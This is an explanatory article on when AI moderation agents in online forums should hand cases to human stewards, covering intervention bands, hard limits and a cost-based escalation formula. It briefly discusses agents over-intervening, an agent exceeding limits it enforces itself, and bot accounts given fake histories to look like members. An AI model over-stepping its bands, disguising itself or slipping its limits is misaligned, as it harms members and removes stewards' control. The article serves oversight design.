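# Human-escalation thresholds for AI agents that intervene in online communities

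## AI agents that intervene in communities, and the stewards they answer to

A human-escalation threshold is a rule for when an AI system must pass a case to a person instead of settling it. Online communities such as forums, chat servers and support groups have long used software to sort posts, but systems built on large language models can do more. An *agent* is an AI system that acts inside a community's conversations by replying, reminding, mediating, hiding or restricting, rather than only labelling posts. An *intervention* is any act by the agent that changes what members see, say or may do. The agent answers to *stewards*, the paid or volunteer humans with recognised authority over the community's rules and members.

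The running example is an invented support forum. Its members write 20,000 messages a day, of which 200 need some response and 2 contain a real crisis signal, such as a member's plan to end their life. The volunteer stewards can together judge 120 cases a day, so even an agent that identified the 200 messages perfectly could not hand them all over. Unless the agent handled the other 80 alone, nobody would handle them that day.

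### Filters and agents

Suppose a member of the invented forum posts a link to a shop. A filter matches the link against a list, removes the post and shows a fixed notice that the forum does not allow advertising. The member posts again without the link, which settles the matter. Such tools are common. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, describe programs that scan for set terms or patterns and either remove the post or flag it for human review, depending on how moderators configure them.

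Suppose a member complains that nobody has answered her question for three days, and a regular tells her to stop whining. An agent might remind the regular of the rule about tone, post in the thread that the question is still open, and limit everyone to one message every ten minutes. The regular replies that the two of them are old friends and have always talked like this, and the member, who is annoyed, agrees.

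A moderator can easily repair most of the filter's mistakes by restoring the post. The agent's mistake is harder to repair because, even if a steward lifts the limit on the thread, the agent has already publicly scolded the regular for a joke between friends, and other members have read it.

### What stewards know

A steward who had been around for a year would probably have left those two alone. A study by Abonizio and colleagues examines how much of moderation depends on this sort of knowledge. ReD Associates, a research firm, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran the study across 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. The researchers spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members. They watched moderators' private channels and asked the moderators to walk through real decisions.

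In one popular subreddit, a long-time user wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. The phrase did not clearly break the platform's policy, and the moderators did not think the user meant violence. A senior moderator flagged it anyway because the same phrase had started fights there before. The post came down quietly, with no warning to its author. In a community about gender and identity, a long personal story contained the words "I'm a real woman", which could be an affirmation or a jab at trans women. A moderator looked up the author's history, found activity in anti-trans spaces, and removed the comment and the user.

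Written rules were a poor guide to what moderators enforced. A Discord server about UFOs banned spam and personal attacks, yet kept a conflict channel where members insulted each other for hours. Moderators still removed slurs and bullying there. An agent relying only on the posted rules would have shut the channel down. All 13 communities had a similar outlet for conflict.

Software can fetch some of this knowledge, such as profiles, post histories and earlier warnings, and several moderators in the study independently sketched a tool that would put these on one screen. An agent with access to those records would have a better chance with the second case than with the first, where the decisive fact was a moderator's memory of earlier fights. Private messages, friendships outside the forum and unwritten exceptions are harder to supply, and a community may not want to supply some of them.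 Human review adds context and authority but does not guarantee a correct answer, since the researchers saw two moderators reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the community.

The study also distinguishes "shielding", or removing harmful posts and people, from "shepherding", or coaching well-meaning members and maintaining community norms. Moderators did not want to automate shepherding, which includes reminding and mediating, and many called it the most meaningful part of their work. They did want help with it, such as editable explanations of rules and summaries of a user's history. One moderator, in an area prone to natural disasters, made an exception and would accept even an overzealous AI during a hurricane, when the whole team loses its connection. The study covered thirteen communities and was conducted by a company developing a moderation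 product, so it cannot settle what moderators everywhere want. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants an agent to do this work, and it suggests that the case for letting an agent act is strongest when no steward can respond in time.

### Errors, rates and scores

An agent makes a *false positive* error when it treats something as a problem when there is none, as with the two friends above, and a *false negative* error when it misses a real problem. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. An agent set to react to fainter signs will miss fewer problems but bother more people who have done nothing wrong.

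How many false positives the stewards see depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all messages that are truly of the type being looked for. On the invented forum, 1% of messages call for some response and 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, are crisis signals. With only two crisis signals in 20,000 messages, even a small error rate on the other 19,998 produces enough false positives to make the two hard to find.

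Many systems give each message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a real case. The score is useful for setting thresholds only if it matches what happens. With a *calibrated score*, about 80% of the messages scored 0.8 are real cases. Calibration describes many cases taken together, so the score can't be used to tell which of those messages are the false alarms.

### Three kinds of rule

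The design combines three kinds of rule, because a score alone cannot carry the whole decision.

| Rule | What it is | On the invented forum |
|---|---|---|
| Band | A range of situations in which the agent may use a stated set of interventions without asking | The agent may remind a member of the rule against advertising |
| Hard threshold | A fixed limit past which the agent must stop and a steward decides, whatever the agent's confidence | The agent has already intervened twice this week against the same member |
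| Bypass category | A type of case that goes to a human without the agent composing any response | A message suggests that its author may be suicidal |

Bands exist because there are 200 cases and stewards can make only 120 judgements, so the agent handles the light, frequent work. Whether a case falls inside a band depends on the kind of situation and how hard the intervention would be to reverse, and scores can also help decide.

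A hard threshold guards against an agent that is confident and wrong. An agent that has misread a friendship may repeat the mistake with high confidence each time. A limit on the number of interventions against one member does not depend on the agent's reading of the friendship, so it can stop the repeated mistakes even when requiring more confidence would not.

Bypass categories cover cases where even a well-phrased automated reply may do harm, or where the person needs someone who can take responsibility. The agent does not try to answer in these cases, but it still has to recognise them, and it can fail to.

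A *handover* transfers a case from the agent to a steward, along with its record and the power to decide it. Leaving a message in a queue that nobody has authority over does not count as a handover. Stewards may be asleep or, if they are volunteers, at their jobs, so the agent may need to take a *holding action*. This is a limited, reversible step that protects people until a steward arrives, such as hiding a post that shows someone's home address.

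### Where the design comes from

The oldest ingredient of human escalation is the review queue, in which software handles the clear cases and people review the doubtful ones. Many platforms relied more on the software in 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued at the time that such automation must be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In the title of a later EFF post, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) concede that it will not be temporary. Advice for companies that run customer communities has since adopted the language of thresholds. CX Today's *Prepare for the AI Community Management Risks Brands Are Only Just Starting to See* recommends explicit rules for when automation pauses and a person steps in, and lists repeated flags on one user, sensitive categories and fast-spreading posts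 as common triggers. This is practitioners' advice, and the article does not test whether the triggers work.

The idea of starting with the lightest intervention has a better-documented source in the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She compared fisheries, irrigation systems and forests that their users had governed for generations with others that had collapsed, and in 1990 proposed eight design principles that characterized the systems that lasted. One of them is *graduated sanctions*, which are penalties that start small and grow with the seriousness and context of the offence. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, Ostrom recalls that this finding puzzled her. She had spent 15 years studying police forces and knew the economics of crime, which held that a penalty must outweigh what the offender gains, but in many of the self-governed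 systems the first penalty was far smaller than that gain.

She explained the first sanction as a form of information. A person may break a rule by mistake or in a difficult week. A token penalty shows them that others noticed, which makes another breach look riskier, and that others still trust them. It also informs the rest of the group. Many people keep to a rule only while they believe most others do, so an offence that draws no response can erode cooperation.

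For an agent, this favours small, early reminders, which also do the least damage when they are mistaken. But the analogy is weaker here, because in Ostrom's cases the sanction came from other users or from officials accountable to them. A reminder from a program shows that the program detected a breach, but members may not take it as a sign that their neighbours noticed. That likely depends on whether they see the agent as acting for stewards they accept.

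The evidence for the principles is fairly good for shared natural resources. Ostrom reports that Michael Cox coded 33 papers in which other scholars had evaluated the principles. Twenty-four were moderately or highly supportive and one was strongly negative. But the count covers the principles as a set, so it does not isolate the effect of graduated sanctions, and the resources studied were forests, pastures, water and fish.

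The closest relative of the whole design is Civic AI, a proposal by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of the University of Oxford. It draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, and it sets out six principles, the "6-Pack of Care": attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. In plainer terms, a system should notice what the people affected notice, have someone answerable for it, work in practice, accept correction, cooperate with others and stay within its bounds. The unit of deployment is a *kami*, after the Shinto spirit that belongs to one river or grove and has no ambition to run the forest. Tang and Green stress that an AI has no such modesty by nature. Builders have to engineer it, with caps on resources, an expiry date and a ban on wider scope without fresh authority and local consent. (Their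 pages often call the AI itself a "steward". Here the word always means a human.)

Under competence, Civic AI requires that a system with weak evidence narrow its scope, hand off or pause "instead of bluffing", and its list of tools to build includes confidence thresholds that trigger a handoff to a human. In its worked example, a city chatbot that handles flood relief claims falls back on a reversible default and sends the claim to a caseworker when a claimant's documents are unreadable. The answers to objections on Civic AI's site also describe two lanes. Citizens deliberate slowly about limits, severity classes and the conditions for a pause, and the system then acts at machine speed within them, as an agent does on a smaller scale within a band.

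Civic AI is a design proposal, not a tested system. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents it "not as a finished framework, but as an invitation". The project acknowledges on its own pages that it needs testing in harder conditions, and it leaves open who has the authority to escalate. Tang describes a small kami that runs on an ordinary laptop and keeps its memory and sources local, which shows that such an agent can be built but gives little evidence of how it would behave in a dispute between two angry members. The project's most striking figures do not come from agents moderating communities. Tang (2026) reports a 94% fall in scam advertisements that impersonate people within a year of a citizens' assembly in Taiwan, which produced recommendations for law.

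Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic doubt under *Plurality and 6pack care*, the text of a talk by Tang. One objected that bounded agents would lose out to any that dropped their limits, and another that the proposal assumes AI is mostly well behaved. Tang replied that the proposal addresses conflict among loyal systems and complements work on making a single system loyal. Competition between superhuman AIs is a remote concern for a support forum, but an agent there may also exceed its limits if it enforces them itself. Tang and Green propose that outside infrastructure verify the limits. On a forum, that would mean account permissions that the agent cannot change.

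*Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in January 2026 that explored what might go wrong if such agents became common. In three groups, the 15 participants designed AI stewards for family life, knowledge archives and sharing out community resources, then spent 20 minutes attacking their own designs. The family agent would sense a wife's low mood and suggest that her husband buy flowers. But an agent that can detect a mood can also detect a lie, so care and surveillance draw on the same data. People who belong to several communities would have several agents making claims on them. Members would learn to game whatever the agent measured. Somebody would also have to govern the agent, and it is unclear who would govern that person.

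Hu calls the work a provocation rather than an empirical study, and notes that no community that would be subject to such an agent has tried the idea. The paper's list of dangers is still useful to a forum's stewards, especially its point about data. An agent would need private context to avoid its worst misreadings, but that context is what members of a support forum have most reason to keep from it.

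## Bands of intervention and what the agent may do alone

When two members of the invented forum start arguing, the agent has seven options. It can do nothing, send a private reminder, reply in the thread, offer to mediate, slow the thread or hide part of it, temporarily stop a member from posting, or remove the member. Each option is a separate band, and the bands are ordered from least to most severe.

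An action falls in a higher or lower band depending on whether a steward can undo it, who sees it, how many people it affects, and what it does to a member's standing in the community.

| Action | Can a steward undo it? | Who sees it | Whom it affects | Effect on standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A steward can still act later | Nobody | Nobody directly | None |
| Private reminder | No, but there is little to undo | One member | One member | None in public |
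| Public reply | Only in part, since people have read it | Everyone in the thread | Whoever it addresses | Small, or large if it names someone |
| Mediation | Only in part | The members in dispute | Two or more members | Small if it stays private |
| Slow or hide a thread | Yes, apart from lost time | Everyone in the thread | Everyone in the thread | Small |
| Restrict a member | Yes, apart from lost time | The member and anyone who notices | One member | Large |
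| Remove a member | Access yes, trust often not | The community | The member and people who relied on them | Very large |

The four properties usually rise together, but an action can be heavy by one and light by another. Suppose forty people are following a thread in which a member called Tom has been rude. Slowing the thread affects all forty, but it singles nobody out and a steward can lift the limit in a second. A public reply telling Tom off affects only him, but forty people read it and will remember it even after a steward deletes it. The slowdown is therefore heavier than the reply by number of people affected, but lighter by reversibility and standing.

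A cautious rule is to set an intervention's band by its most serious property. On the invented forum, the agent may reply in public only if it doesn't single anyone out. A public reply to a named member needs a steward's approval, a requirement that would have prevented the scolding of the two old friends.

The lower bands have to cover the 80 cases a day that the stewards don't have time for. The limits in the next table are invented, like the forum, and a real community would choose its own.

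| Band | What triggers it | What the agent may do alone | What it logs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Anything that no other band covers | Keep reading | Near misses only, so that stewards can check a sample | Another band's trigger |
| Private reminder | A draft or message seems to break a written rule | Show the author the rule and let them post anyway | The rule, the message and the author's choice | The author's choice; no second reminder about the same message |
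| Public reply | A thread has lost its question, or several members are breaking the same rule | Post one message, marked as automated, that names nobody | The reply and the messages that prompted it | The reply itself, or a member's objection |
| Mediation | Two members keep arguing about each other, and both accept an offer | Summarise both positions and ask questions | Both acceptances and everything the agent writes | A settlement, either member's withdrawal, or 24 hours |
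| Slow or hide | Attacks continue faster than stewards can respond | Limit everyone to one message per ten minutes for an hour, or hide one message | The start time, the reason and any hidden text | The timer, or a steward's decision |
| Restrict | A member carries on the attack elsewhere and no steward is available | Pause that member's posting for up to an hour, as a holding action | The messages, earlier interventions and the alert to stewards | The timer, or a steward's decision |
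| Remove | No trigger | Nothing, beyond preparing the record | The record | A steward's decision |

An argument between members can pass through all of these bands, as in this hypothetical example. Ines, who has a chronic illness, asks the forum whether to tell her employer about it. Tom advises her not to, and another member, Ruth, replies that his advice is terrible.

### Why doing nothing is the default

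Ruth's reply is blunt, but it is about the advice, so the agent does nothing. Of the 20,000 daily messages, 19,800 need no response. If the agent intervened in only 1% of those, it would make 198 needless interventions a day, almost as many as the 200 messages that do need a response. Waiting also keeps the other options open, because the agent can still send a reminder in five minutes but cannot take back one it has already sent.

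Language models may need this default more than people do. *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) compared when people and models would step into a discussion. It used 721 usable excerpts, each six comments long, from online forums, formal debates, broadcasts and story-sharing sessions. Ten experts in computational social science and six open-source models rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would encourage something in the excerpt, discourage something or leave it alone.

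Most experts left most excerpts alone. The rates at which they would encourage someone clustered at roughly 20–30% and 35–40%. The models intervened far more often, though the study plots their rates without giving the figures. In 36 excerpts (5%), no expert agreed with the majority of the models. In the five clearest of these, people were telling stories and there was no dispute to calm. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that the models treated neutral talk as an opportunity for praise. That habit would be tiresome on a support forum, where members often tell each other about their lives.

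Some of the gap may come from the method. The experts were warned that participants react badly to too many interventions, but the models' prompts left this warning out. The analysis also counted a score of 3 or more for encouragement as an intervention, even if the same rater gave "leave it alone" a higher score, so raters who stayed near the middle of the scale counted as eager to intervene.

The excerpts also omitted most of what a steward would know, such as the members' history and the community's norms. The discussions were mostly in English. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

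In a second test in the same study, models read a comment and the three before it, then predicted whether a facilitator had spoken next. OLMo 7B, a small model, predicted an intervention almost every time. It caught 99% of the real interventions, but only 32% of those it predicted had happened. Qwen 32B, a larger model, caught about a tenth of the real ones. A text classifier that the researchers trained for the task caught 56%, and 40% of the interventions it predicted had happened.

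A forum therefore has to count how often its agent acts, rather than assume that it will err towards acting, and count again whenever someone changes the model or the prompt. Discourse, which makes forum software, saw how much the prompt matters when it tried a model on its own forum. With the first prompt, the model flagged nothing, and because the forum was already friendly, the developer couldn't tell whether the system was working. When a new prompt told the model to judge every post sceptically, alerts flooded the moderators' chat channel.

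Silence can also do harm because, as Ostrom argued, people may stop keeping a rule if they see others break it without any response. The right threshold for intervening depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless intervention.

### Private reminders

Tom repeats his advice, and Ruth starts to write that only a coward would hide an illness. Before the message appears, the agent shows her the forum's rule on personal remarks and asks whether she wants to edit, delete or post it.

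In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a prompt like this on Twitter for six weeks with 219,052 users. Half of them saw it whenever they tried to send a reply that Twitter's classifier rated as offensive, up to twice a day. This group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other half and about as many replies overall, so the prompt did not seem to silence people. The replies they received were also slightly less offensive.

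Most individual prompts did not stop or improve the reply. Users sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers read a sample of the revisions and found that only 37% were less offensive than the original. In others, the user had only put asterisks in a swear word, and 3% were more offensive.

Users also became more likely to ignore the prompt each time they saw it. This favours a strict limit on reminders, even though each one takes only a moment to read. The classifier had picked fairly clear cases, since annotators judged 95% of a labelled sample to be toxic. An agent that reacts to weaker signs of toxicity may do worse. All three researchers worked at Twitter at the time.

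Some reminders need no language model. Reddit's Post Guidance checks a draft against patterns that each community's moderators write, then shows a message or blocks the post. In r/AskReddit, it can require that a title end with a question mark. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues randomly gave the feature to some of the 97,616 people who began a post in 33 communities over 63 days. People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number still up after 72 hours rose by 5.8%. Reports from members fell by 9.4%, and removals by Reddit's automatic filter fell by 34.9%.

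The feature did not significantly change how many posts human moderators removed, and it did not make people more active. The communities had also volunteered for the trial, and two of the four authors worked at Reddit during it. Still, this evidence is stronger than any available for the higher bands, and it comes from a tool that does not assess tone. The invented forum would do well to use pattern matching for rules it can check, such as the one on advertising, and keep the agent for rules like the one on personal remarks.

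Ruth posts her message unchanged, as most Twitter users did. The agent logs her choice and does not remind her again.

### Public replies

Tom answers that Ruth has obviously never held down a job. Five others take sides, and nobody is talking to Ines any more. The agent posts one message, marked as automated. It repeats Ines's question and links to the rule on personal remarks, without mentioning Ruth or Tom.

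Some evidence supports messages that address everyone. *The Language of Approval* (2025) summarises an experiment in which J. Nathan Matias pinned a short comment containing the rules to discussions in Reddit's r/science community. First-time commenters' compliance rose by about 8.4 percentage points, and newcomers' participation rose by about 70%. But a pinned comment is there before anyone misbehaves, and a reply posted halfway through a quarrel is more likely to look like an accusation, even if it names no one.

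Replies aimed at the offender have a mixed record. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) reviews research on posts that rebut hateful content. Some studies found that offenders produced less hate afterwards, while others found that the rebuttal encouraged more. The outcome depended on the speaker, the target, the strategy used and how the researchers measured success. This is another reason not to let the agent post named replies.

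*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes a field experiment on Reddit in which the researchers wrote every reply themselves, using seven de-escalation strategies. Before automating anything, a team member posted replies by hand and watched how communities reacted. A forum could do the same before it lets an agent post.

The agent should not copy the way the team prepared its accounts. Team members first used them to comment elsewhere on Reddit, giving each a history of activity that can make a bot look like an ordinary member. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) recommends that systems disclose AI involvement and give users and communities a way to contest or opt out of automated replies. It also calls for limits on profiling, because a system that tailors its replies to someone's past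 comments could equally be used for manipulation. On a support forum, those comments may include a diagnosis.

### Mediation

Ruth and Tom are now arguing about each other. The agent sends each of them a private offer to mediate. If both accept, it will summarise what each claims, let them correct the summary, and ask what they would want Ines to know. It will not say who is right.

The most direct test of language models as mediators involved no live disputants. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 hostile Reddit threads, divided mediation into two tasks and tested twelve models on them. In "judgment", a model identified unfair claims, emotional triggers and points where the argument escalated. In "steering", it wrote a message to calm the exchange. Another language model scored the results against a list of principles for each conversation,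 which human annotators had checked.

Average scores fell in a narrow range, from 7.81 to 8.41 out of 10, with commercial models mostly ahead of open ones. The paper names Llama-3-8B as the judge, which is much smaller than some of the models it scored. It is hard to tell from a score of 8.4 how two angry people would respond.

To estimate the effect on users, Li and colleagues inserted the mediator's message into a thread and had a language model write the users' next replies. The simulated users became less toxic and used fewer exclamation marks, but their argumentativeness barely changed. Simulated users have no pride to protect and no history with each other, so the drop in toxicity is weak evidence about real ones. The paper also names the simulator as Qwen3-4B in one place and Llama-3-8B in another, which makes the result harder to interpret. The models' mediation messages were considerably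 longer, more formal and less readable than those by human mediators.

Real people may not want to talk to the mediator at all. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities and had chatbots approach users who had posted toxic comments. About 12% responded. The researchers took this as a sign that many such users are willing to talk, which is fair given how many users post toxic comments. But mediation needs two willing people in the same argument, while these chatbots needed only one.

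On this evidence, a forum could reasonably leave mediation off until it has tried the feature with a steward present. In the invented argument, Ruth accepts the offer of mediation but Tom declines, so the agent's role in this band ends.

### Slowing, restricting and removing

Thirty messages arrive in a thread in twenty minutes. The agent limits everyone in the thread to one message every ten minutes for an hour. Ruth uses hers to write that Tom is probably faking his illness. The agent hides the message, tells Ruth why, and sends it to the stewards.

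Ruth then starts a new thread about Tom. Under the band for restrictions, the agent could normally pause her posting for an hour. But the reminder and the hidden message already count as two interventions against her this week, so the limit on repeated action applies and the agent alerts a steward instead. The steward remembers that Ruth once lost a job after hiding her own diagnosis. He closes the new thread, writes to her himself and asks Tom whether he is all right. Nobody considers removing her, but if somebody did, the agent's role would be to gather the messages and the log.

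An agent can also ask participants to agree before it restricts anyone. Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes an automated moderator for online group discussions in which each person speaks for up to 45 seconds. Software transcribes the speech and scores it for toxicity. If the score passes a threshold, the bot privately asks the listeners whether the speaker is being offensive. If a majority say yes, it cuts the speaker off for a few minutes.

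The score only triggers the question, the listeners supply the context, and the penalty is short. That works well in a small group with an agenda. In Ruth and Tom's thread, the listeners have already taken sides, and a vote could show only which side is larger, so a steward's approval is safer. The developer at Discourse reached a similar view after a colleague suggested asking the bot to ban a troublesome user for three days. He thought the software would need a tool for requesting approval before a bot could act on a moderator's behalf.

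### What administrators would delegate

People who run communities may consider more than severity when they rank actions. For *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India. The administrators drafted rules with WhatsApp's chatbot and then looked at mock-ups of an assistant that could summarise problems, report violations and warn members.

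Administrators of large groups generally liked the summaries and the suggestions for new rules. Opinions on warnings were more divided. In close-knit groups, most administrators wanted to write to an offender themselves, perhaps by editing a draft from the AI. One said that a message from the AI to a friend would feel like "AI censorship". Some administrators of large, formal groups liked public warnings because they don't single anyone out, but such warnings could seem passive-aggressive in a group of friends.

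Others wanted the AI to deliver the warning because it was not a person. A woman who ran a large group of computer science students said that men sometimes posted adult humour there and might harass her if she confronted them. A few administrators of small groups also liked the idea of an AI "bad cop" that would spare them from correcting an elderly relative. Abonizio and colleagues found that moderators did not want to automate such work, but these cases suggest that some do when it exposes them to abuse or awkwardness.

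A private reminder that strangers might welcome can therefore insult friends. In its lower bands, a forum could have the agent wait longer when two members have a long friendly history. The agent would need data to recognize that history, and the administrators were also wary of sharing it. Many felt they had no right to give an AI access to the group's messages without the members' consent, and almost all opposed sharing messages about health or politics.

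The study is limited because all the participants had attended college, none was older than 40, and they were reacting to mock-ups. An administrator who likes the idea of an agent acting as a bad cop might change her mind after it reprimands one of her relatives.

### Five levels of autonomy

The ladder sets the agent's autonomy separately for each action, whereas most descriptions of autonomy apply to a whole system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. On the invented forum, one agent works at several of these levels in the same afternoon.

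| Level | The user's role | Nearest match on the invented forum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A steward considers a removal, and the agent gathers the record |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over | A steward and the agent draft a reply to a named member together |
| 3 | Consultant: gives direction while the agent leads | The agent mediates and asks a steward how the community reads a rule |
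| 4 | Approver: responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step | The agent proposes to restrict a member for a day |
| 5 | Observer: can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent sends private reminders |

The reminders fit level 5 only loosely, because stewards can rewrite them or change their trigger at any time, and a level 5 agent in this scheme accepts no such input. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

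They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a highly capable agent can still be required to ask before every step. For a forum, this means that a better model is not in itself a reason to widen a band. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which for an AI system depends largely on the tools it has. The forum limits both autonomy and agency by requiring approval for long restrictions and giving the agent's account no permission to remove anyone. The second limit holds even if the agent misjudges when to ask.

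Feng and colleagues leave such misjudgements as an open problem at level 4, since an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. A ladder helps because stewards rank the actions in advance, but the agent can still misread the situation and mistake a joke for an attack. Feng and colleagues also leave open the problem that a bored approver at that level may agree to everything.

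The five levels don't account for forum members, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. On a forum, that means the stewards who set the agent to work, not members like Ruth and Tom. Stewards could keep close control of an agent and still give members no say over whether it comments on their quarrels. On the invented forum, members can turn off private reminders and refuse mediation, but they cannot opt out of a slowed thread, because the limit also protects people like Ines.

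## Setting the escalation line from probabilities and costs

The bands limit what the agent may do, but they don't set how sure it must be before acting. On the invented forum, one member writes to another, "Still pretending to be ill, then?" This could be an attack, or a joke between two people who both hear that question from their relatives. The agent scores the message 0.3. If its scores are calibrated, about three in ten messages with that score are attacks. The agent can leave the message up, hide it or ask a steward.

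### The two-line rule

Each option's expected cost is the cost of a bad outcome multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that a case is real, *R* the cost of a steward's review, *I* the cost of a wrong intervention and *M* the cost of a missed harm. Suppose for now that stewards always decide correctly and that intervening in a real case prevents all the harm.

- Leaving the message up costs *pM*, because it does damage only if the case is real.
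- Acting costs (1 − *p*)*I*, because it does damage only if the case is not real.
- Escalating costs *R* either way.

Asking a steward has a lower expected cost than leaving the message alone when *R* < *pM*, or *p* > *R*/*M*. It has a lower expected cost than acting when *R* < (1 − *p*)*I*, or *p* < 1 − *R*/*I*. The agent therefore leaves the message alone when *p* is below *R*/*M*, acts when *p* is above 1 − *R*/*I*, and asks a steward when *p* is between these two lines. The interval between them is called the escalation range here to distinguish it from the bands of intervention.

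Suppose a review costs 1, wrongly hiding a joke costs 10 and missing an attack costs 50. Escalation then has the lowest expected cost when the probability of an attack is between 1/50 = 0.02 and 1 − 1/10 = 0.90.

| Probability that the case is real | Cost of leaving | Cost of acting | Cost of escalating | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1 | Leave |
| 0.30 | 15 | 7 | 1 | Escalate |
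| 0.80 | 40 | 2 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Act |

Without stewards, there would be a single line, at the probability where leaving and acting have the same expected cost. With these numbers, that probability is *I*/(*I* + *M*) = 10/60, or about 0.17. Either choice there has an expected cost of 8.3, so a review that costs more than that is never worth it. In general, the escalation range exists only if *R*/*M* + *R*/*I* is less than 1. The cost of a review also has to include the other cases a steward could have read in the same time, so it rises when stewards are busy.

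The upper line differs between interventions. If a needless private reminder has a cost of 2, the agent can send one at a probability of 0.50. If wrongly pausing a member's posting has a cost of 25, the agent needs a probability of 0.96 to do it. This matches the order of the bands, in which heavier interventions require more certainty.

But light interventions often fail to prevent the harm, as most of the prompts on Twitter did. If a reminder prevents only half of a harm worth 50, sending one in a real case still leaves a harm of 25, so asking a steward is better than relying on the reminder, however sure the agent is.

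### Chow's reject option

The idea behind the rule comes from machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) covers characters corrupted by poor printing or electrical noise. The machine could name a character or reject it. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, then derived the system with the lowest expected cost. Engineers now call the ability to reject a character the *reject option*.

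*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the modern form of *Chow's rule*, which gives every error a cost of 1 and every rejection a cost *c* between 0 and 0.5. The machine rejects a case when its best guess has a probability below 1 − *c*. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the two-line rule with *I* and *M* both equal to 1 and *R* equal to *c*, so the lines fall at *c* and 1 − *c* and meet when *c* is 0.5. Above 0.5, rejecting is always worse than guessing, because even a coin flip has an average cost of only 0.5.

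The forum's lines are lopsided because a missed attack costs five times as much as a wrongly hidden joke.

### When stewards make mistakes

Now suppose that stewards get a share *e* of cases wrong, whether or not the case is real. Escalating then costs the review plus the expected cost of the steward's mistake:

*R* + *e*[*pM* + (1 − *p*)*I*]

If stewards err in 10% of cases, this becomes 1 + 0.1 × [50*p* + 10(1 − *p*)], which simplifies to 2 + 4*p*. The lower line is where leaving costs the same as escalating:

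50*p* = 2 + 4*p*, so *p* = 2/46 ≈ 0.04

The upper line is where acting costs the same as escalating:

10(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p*, so *p* = 8/14 ≈ 0.57

For other costs and error rates, the lower line is (*R* + *eI*) / [(1 − *e*)*M* + *eI*] and the upper line is [(1 − *e*)*I* − *R*] / [(1 − *e*)*I* + *eM*].

The upper line drops from 0.90 to 0.57 because stewards sometimes dismiss real attacks, which is the error with the highest cost. At a probability of 0.8, hiding the message costs 2 and escalating costs 5.2, of which 4 comes from the one in ten real attacks that stewards would dismiss. More volunteers would not solve this, because even if reviews were free, the escalation range would run only from 0.02 to 0.64. With the review cost included, the range disappears when stewards err in 44% of cases.

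A forum should be cautious about using this result to let its agent act alone between 0.57 and 0.90. The result depends on the assumptions that stewards err as often on obvious attacks as on borderline ones and that they ignore the agent's score. A steward who can read the thread and see a score of 0.8 probably dismisses fewer than one in ten real attacks. Members may also resent a program's mistake more than a steward's, which would raise *I* and move the line back up. The 10% error rate is invented, so a real forum would have to measure its own stewards' errors before moving the line.

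### Communities that cannot put a price on harm

Both lines depend only on the ratios between the three costs, since doubling all three leaves the lines where they were. Stewards therefore don't need an absolute figure for the cost of an attack on a sick person. To set the lower line, they can ask how many messages they would be willing to read to catch one real attack. If the answer is 50, the lower line is 1/50. To set the upper line, they can ask how many reviews they would be willing to do to avoid wrongly hiding one joke. If the answer is 10, the upper line is 1 − 1/10.

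A team can also work backwards from its line to the tradeoff it implies. If it sets its lower line at 0.20, it is treating one missed attack as equally bad as five reviews, even if it never discussed that tradeoff. If the team thinks a missed attack is worse than that, the line is too high.

Chow also proposed fixing the share of cases the machine may leave undecided and then minimising errors, which avoids having to put a number on harm. On the invented forum, the agent would send stewards the 120 cases it was least sure about each day. But this method counts all errors alike, so a squabble scored 0.5 would come ahead of a message with a 5% chance of being a vicious attack. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes separate limits on how many real cases and how many harmless ones the system may leave undecided, which gives some control over each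 kind of error.

Other methods derive the thresholds from the data alone. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) suggests that such values can serve as "objective" references when costs are unknown. They are objective in that nobody chose them, but the data don't show what a missed attack does to a member. The questions about ratios are a better starting point for a support forum. If stewards would refuse any ratio, as they might for a threat to someone's life, the agent should not make the decision, however confident it is.

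### Why the score has to be calibrated

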